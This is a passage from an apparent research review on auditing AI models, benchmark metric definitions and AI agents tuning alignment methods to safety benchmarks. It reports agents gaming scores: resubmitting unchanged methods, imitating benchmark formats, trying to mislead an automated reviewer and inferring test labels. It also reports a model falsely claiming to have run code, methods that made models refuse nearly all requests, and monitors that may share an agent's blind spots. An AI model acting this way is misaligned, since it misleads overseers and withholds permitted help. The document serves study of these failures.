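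Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge, chat quality, and how natural a model's reasoning and activations are compared with those of the original model. In an older suite of models with a hidden decision rule, chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original level and the naturalness of the reasoning to 47%. They retrained 80 of these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the scores recovered significantly. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

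This complicates the view that realistic models are harder to audit. On models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also worked better when a model had kept more of its general knowledge. In a new suite of medical models with planted biases, racial bias was easier to detect in models with higher medical accuracy, while gender bias was harder to detect in models with better chat quality. These are correlations, so they don't show that the damage itself made the behaviour easier or harder to find.

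Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over SFT, advise against routinely adding ordinary chat data, and suggest blending the finished model with the original. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after training, the blended weights are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁.

A q of 1 keeps all of the training and a q of 0 removes it. In one medical model with an age bias, a q of 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before but brought the model closer to the original on the other measures. The bias became too weak to use once q fell to 0.6 or below. Researchers could also over-optimise these measures of realism, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that scores well on all of them may still differ from a naturally faulty one.

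### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on natural faults. Its method trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily than one that doesn't. The researchers compare the result with that of the same training when all the adjustable weights can change.

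They first tried the method on five pairs of their own models, with a behaviour planted in one model of each pair. In every pair, the model with the planted behaviour picked it up more readily. They then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama, including only models that showed their behaviour clearly enough. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen model, most clearly when 10 to 20% of the adjustable weights could change.

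The next tests covered behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through large numbers of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training with 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. The method also distinguished Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that don't.

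Marks asked for this kind of check on natural faults, and the method passed it. But there were only two cases, and an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, whereas AuditBench's agent starts without a hint. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. They used AuditBench's models but their own measure of success, so their results can't be ranked against AuditBench's 13 configurations. To make that comparison, they would have to run the AuditBench procedure as a shared core and report its score alongside their own tests.

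### Metrics with the same name

The wider field of AI safety has a similar problem with scores. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and records how each defines its metrics. Only seven count as popular, and many of the others use familiar metric names for different measurements.

"Safety score", for example, measures whether a model withholds forbidden information in one benchmark, whether its answers are safe for a particular user in another, and whether they meet weighted medical criteria in a third. "Attack success rate" usually refers to attempts to make a model break its rules, but some benchmarks count every successful attempt and others count successful strategies. If a tester tries each of 20 strategies five times and each works once, the success rate is 20% by attempts and 100% by strategies.

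Studies of auditing measure success differently. Sheshadri and colleagues count an audit as a success if one of ten guesses is right, while Wang and colleagues have a language model rate the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. Even if both studies used the same test models, a reader could not compare their success rates without rescoring the audits.

Solanke recommends that every benchmark define each metric exactly, including who or what judges the answers and how the results are combined. Solanke's catalogue documents name clashes but does not count how often they occur. Exact definitions would also help readers interpret the results of AI agents that tune alignment methods to several public benchmarks at once, as in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner.

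## AI agents that tune alignment methods to benchmarks

Researchers can use AI agents to test, on a small scale, how the choice of benchmark affects which methods win, because they can start the same search again with other benchmarks. Nobody can rerun the past decade of image classification this way. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported such an experiment, in which agents looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of language models, with either one benchmark or several counting towards the score.

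### How the agents worked

The main study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it processes. Nobody had planted these faults, unlike those in AuditBench.

For each failure, a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same small open model, with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's code and results. Each team stopped when its scores levelled off or after 48 hours, and nine of the ten teams tried between 151 and 221 methods.

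All methods for a given failure had the same starting model, the same computing budget and the same three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test examples, and one other benchmark stayed hidden from them. They could choose the training objective and most of the data, but couldn't use benchmark data or copy the answers of a stronger model. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's results on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

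### Scoring with a geometric mean

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closes:

c = (trained − untrained) / (1 − untrained).

On RAGTruth, which tests whether a model's answers stick to a source document, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised the score to 0.704 would gain 0.127 out of a possible 0.423, closing 30% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 (c = 0.30). If training lowers the score, c is negative.

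The overall score for k benchmarks is the geometric mean,

G = (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k),

or zero if any c is zero or negative. The table compares it with an ordinary average for four imaginary methods.

| Share of the gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

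With an ordinary average, the third method would beat the fourth. The geometric mean makes it harder for an agent to offset a weak score on one benchmark with a very high score on another.

The best methods scored between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). A low overall score can hide a large gain on one benchmark. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third to score 26% overall.

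### One benchmark or several

One additional prompt-injection team was scored only on the benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection. Chen and colleagues retrained the team's winning method from its code and also tested it on three benchmarks that were not used in the search. Two of these use attacks from the online game Tensor Trust, and the third, InjecAgent, tests models that use software tools.

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
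|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (the only one that counted) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

The gain on Open-Prompt-Injection survived retraining, so it wasn't one lucky run, but it did not carry over to either Tensor Trust benchmark, which makes it a case of task overfitting. In the main study, where all three benchmarks counted toward the score, the best method scored 79%. Since no benchmark can contribute more than 1 to the product, that method must have closed at least 0.79³, or 49%, of the gap on each benchmark. The agents could therefore find a method that worked on all three when all three counted toward the score.

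Chen and colleagues leave the InjecAgent result out of their discussion, and it appears only in their chart. The result matters because InjecAgent was the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. If the researchers had tested the single-benchmark method on InjecAgent alone, they would have concluded that it worked on new kinds of attack.

A larger experiment concerned jailbreaks, which are harmful requests phrased to get round a model's safety training. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, and each team used a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three scores that had not counted in its search. For every team, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

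That average is hard to interpret because, according to the web version of the study by Chen and colleagues, one of the three scores is the share of harmless requests that the model still answers. A model that refused more requests of every kind would do better on the two jailbreak benchmarks and worse on this one, and the changes could cancel out. But only one of the three scores rose, so at least one of the jailbreak scores must have fallen.

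In the main study, HarmBench and two versions of JailbreakBench counted together, and the leading method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark, StrongREJECT. It beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If training had no effect and each result were a coin flip, this would happen about once in 1,000 studies.

These experiments are good evidence that one benchmark is too few, but they don't show how many are enough. Nobody tried two benchmarks, or three very similar ones, so we can't separate the effect of having more benchmarks from the effect of having more varied ones. The single-benchmark jailbreak teams also had eight agents instead of five. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict how well a method tuned to a particular benchmark would generalize, and recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

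The researchers ran most conditions only once. Removing parts of the agents' set-up, such as the forum where they shared findings, changed scores by about six to nine points, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of a condition. This kind of noise is too small to explain the difference between 70.9% and 2.0%, but that difference comes from one team and one choice of benchmark.

### Refusing everything

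The easiest way to do well on a jailbreak benchmark is to make the model refuse every request. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made the jailbreak models refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, while the accepted methods closed 28.6% and 43.1%. The most extreme model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

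Adding more safety benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because a model that refuses everything can do well on most of them. In a separate week-long run, 12 agents worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, and their methods were scored on ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 out of 100, but it made the model refuse too much. The best acceptable method reached 21.6. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. A benchmark suite therefore also needs a test on which excessive refusal lowers the score.

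The checks on general ability in the main study were less strict. The model became worse at following instructions under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each method still passed because the test had only 200 prompts, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But a drop under every method is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic's summary claim that the methods improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities" is too generous.

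### How independent the final tests were

The InjecAgent result shows that a single hidden benchmark can miss task overfitting. The study's hidden benchmarks were also fairly similar to the scored ones by design, because each had to test the same cause of the failure. For example, the scored and hidden deception benchmarks both test whether a model lies under pressure, but not whether it lies when instructed to.

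For two of the ten failures, the researchers took the hidden test from a benchmark that the agents were already tuning to. The power-seeking test used other text-adventure games from the same collection, and the privacy test used the section of a benchmark on European data-protection law. A method can do well on both the tuning tasks and the hidden test by exploiting a pattern that runs through the whole benchmark.

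*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which agents exploited patterns in the benchmark data. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could do well without solving the intended research problem. Methods that exploited such patterns in the mathematics and coding data also passed tests on separate questions chosen to differ from the training questions. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets while searching for methods, then testing the methods on entirely new ones.

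Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to select a method for further tests, choosing the highest scorer among the leading methods for each failure. In one test, they applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. But they measured those gains on the same hidden benchmark, so a method that happened to suit it would have had an advantage in both the selection and the test.

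The auditing program Petri provided a more independent test, because nobody had used its scores to choose the methods. It generates new scenarios and converses with the model for up to five turns. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length. This is the study's best evidence that the improvements extend beyond the benchmarks, although another language model judged the conversations and Petri only approximates real use.

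### Smaller gains near the top of the leaderboard

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods lower on the leaderboard. The scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

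Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the benchmark ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle one, and the method near the bottom made the model worse even though its benchmark score was slightly above zero.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations:

- The benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which higher scores no longer correspond to anything Petri measures.
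- The models may be too small, or the training too short, for much safer behaviour.
- Returns may be logarithmic, so that equal gains in safety need ever larger gains in score. The curve would then look flat near the top even though progress was steady.

Four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle the question, and the results for the two failures may have different explanations. On prompt injection, the winner's score of 2.1 is close to the best possible score of 1, so there was little room to improve. On deception, the winner's 5.7 leaves plenty of room, so a ceiling in the benchmarks or a limit in the model is more plausible. Luck may also have inflated the winners' benchmark scores.

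### Hundreds of methods in two days

Luck raises the best score more as more methods are tried. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 30% of the gap on each of three benchmarks, and each benchmark has 200 test examples and an untrained score of 0.5. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean across the three benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.04 from chance alone. The best of the 150 would score about 0.40 instead of 0.30. A human research group might need years to try that many methods, but a team of agents does it in two days.

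The number of attempts also affects the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 methods. This is another baseline that was tuned less than the method it was compared with, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct.

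A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method, a rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers excluded all 39 from the results.

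The true number may be higher, because the program could count only the cheating it detected. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights and training may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of different people, so a monitor and an agent might overlook the same problems. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but doesn't assume that later models will.

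Rules alone are not a reliable safeguard either. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents trained small models to do well on a given benchmark, and all of them showed they knew the rule against using test data. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, still gamed a function-calling test with three of the four models it trained.

Wen and colleagues had more trouble with cheating than the later study did. In a week of tuning, two of the researchers reached a main score of 0.23 at best, where 1 means the strong model did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Their agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit as often as they liked, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, while others worked out test labels from the scores they received. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as low as about ten in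 hundreds of hours of work. One of the top methods raised a production-scale model's score by half a point, which was within the noise.

Agents can search quickly without severely overfitting the test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let agents search for good models on eight datasets, with only a validation score as feedback. They summarised each winning strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens and gave it to a new agent without access to the validation data. The new agents largely matched the original results. A summary that short has little room for quirks of individual validation examples, so most of the gains must have come from choices that generalise.

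But when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score no matter what, the validation result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. These extra gains disappeared when new agents worked from the short summaries.

*AIRA_2* (2026) is more pessimistic about agents in machine-learning competitions. It cites experiments in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, and it attributes part of this gap to reusing the validation data. The gap probably overstates the overfitting, because choosing by test score also rewards luck in the test set, as in the experiments on tuning image classifiers.

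The most useful safeguard in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues was a version of the Ladder that showed agents only whether a new model beat the previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores, so organisers can give less feedback without necessarily slowing the search. But this would not have prevented the task overfitting seen on Open-Prompt-Injection.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that when agents optimise for human approval, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues consider their own setting safer because they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to determine whether a method works. Selecting by benchmark can still favour methods with faults the benchmarks don't measure, such as the decline in following instructions. A hidden benchmark can reveal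 some of these faults, but it will become another validation set if researchers check it after every run and adjust the next one in response, and two-day runs make this happen sooner.
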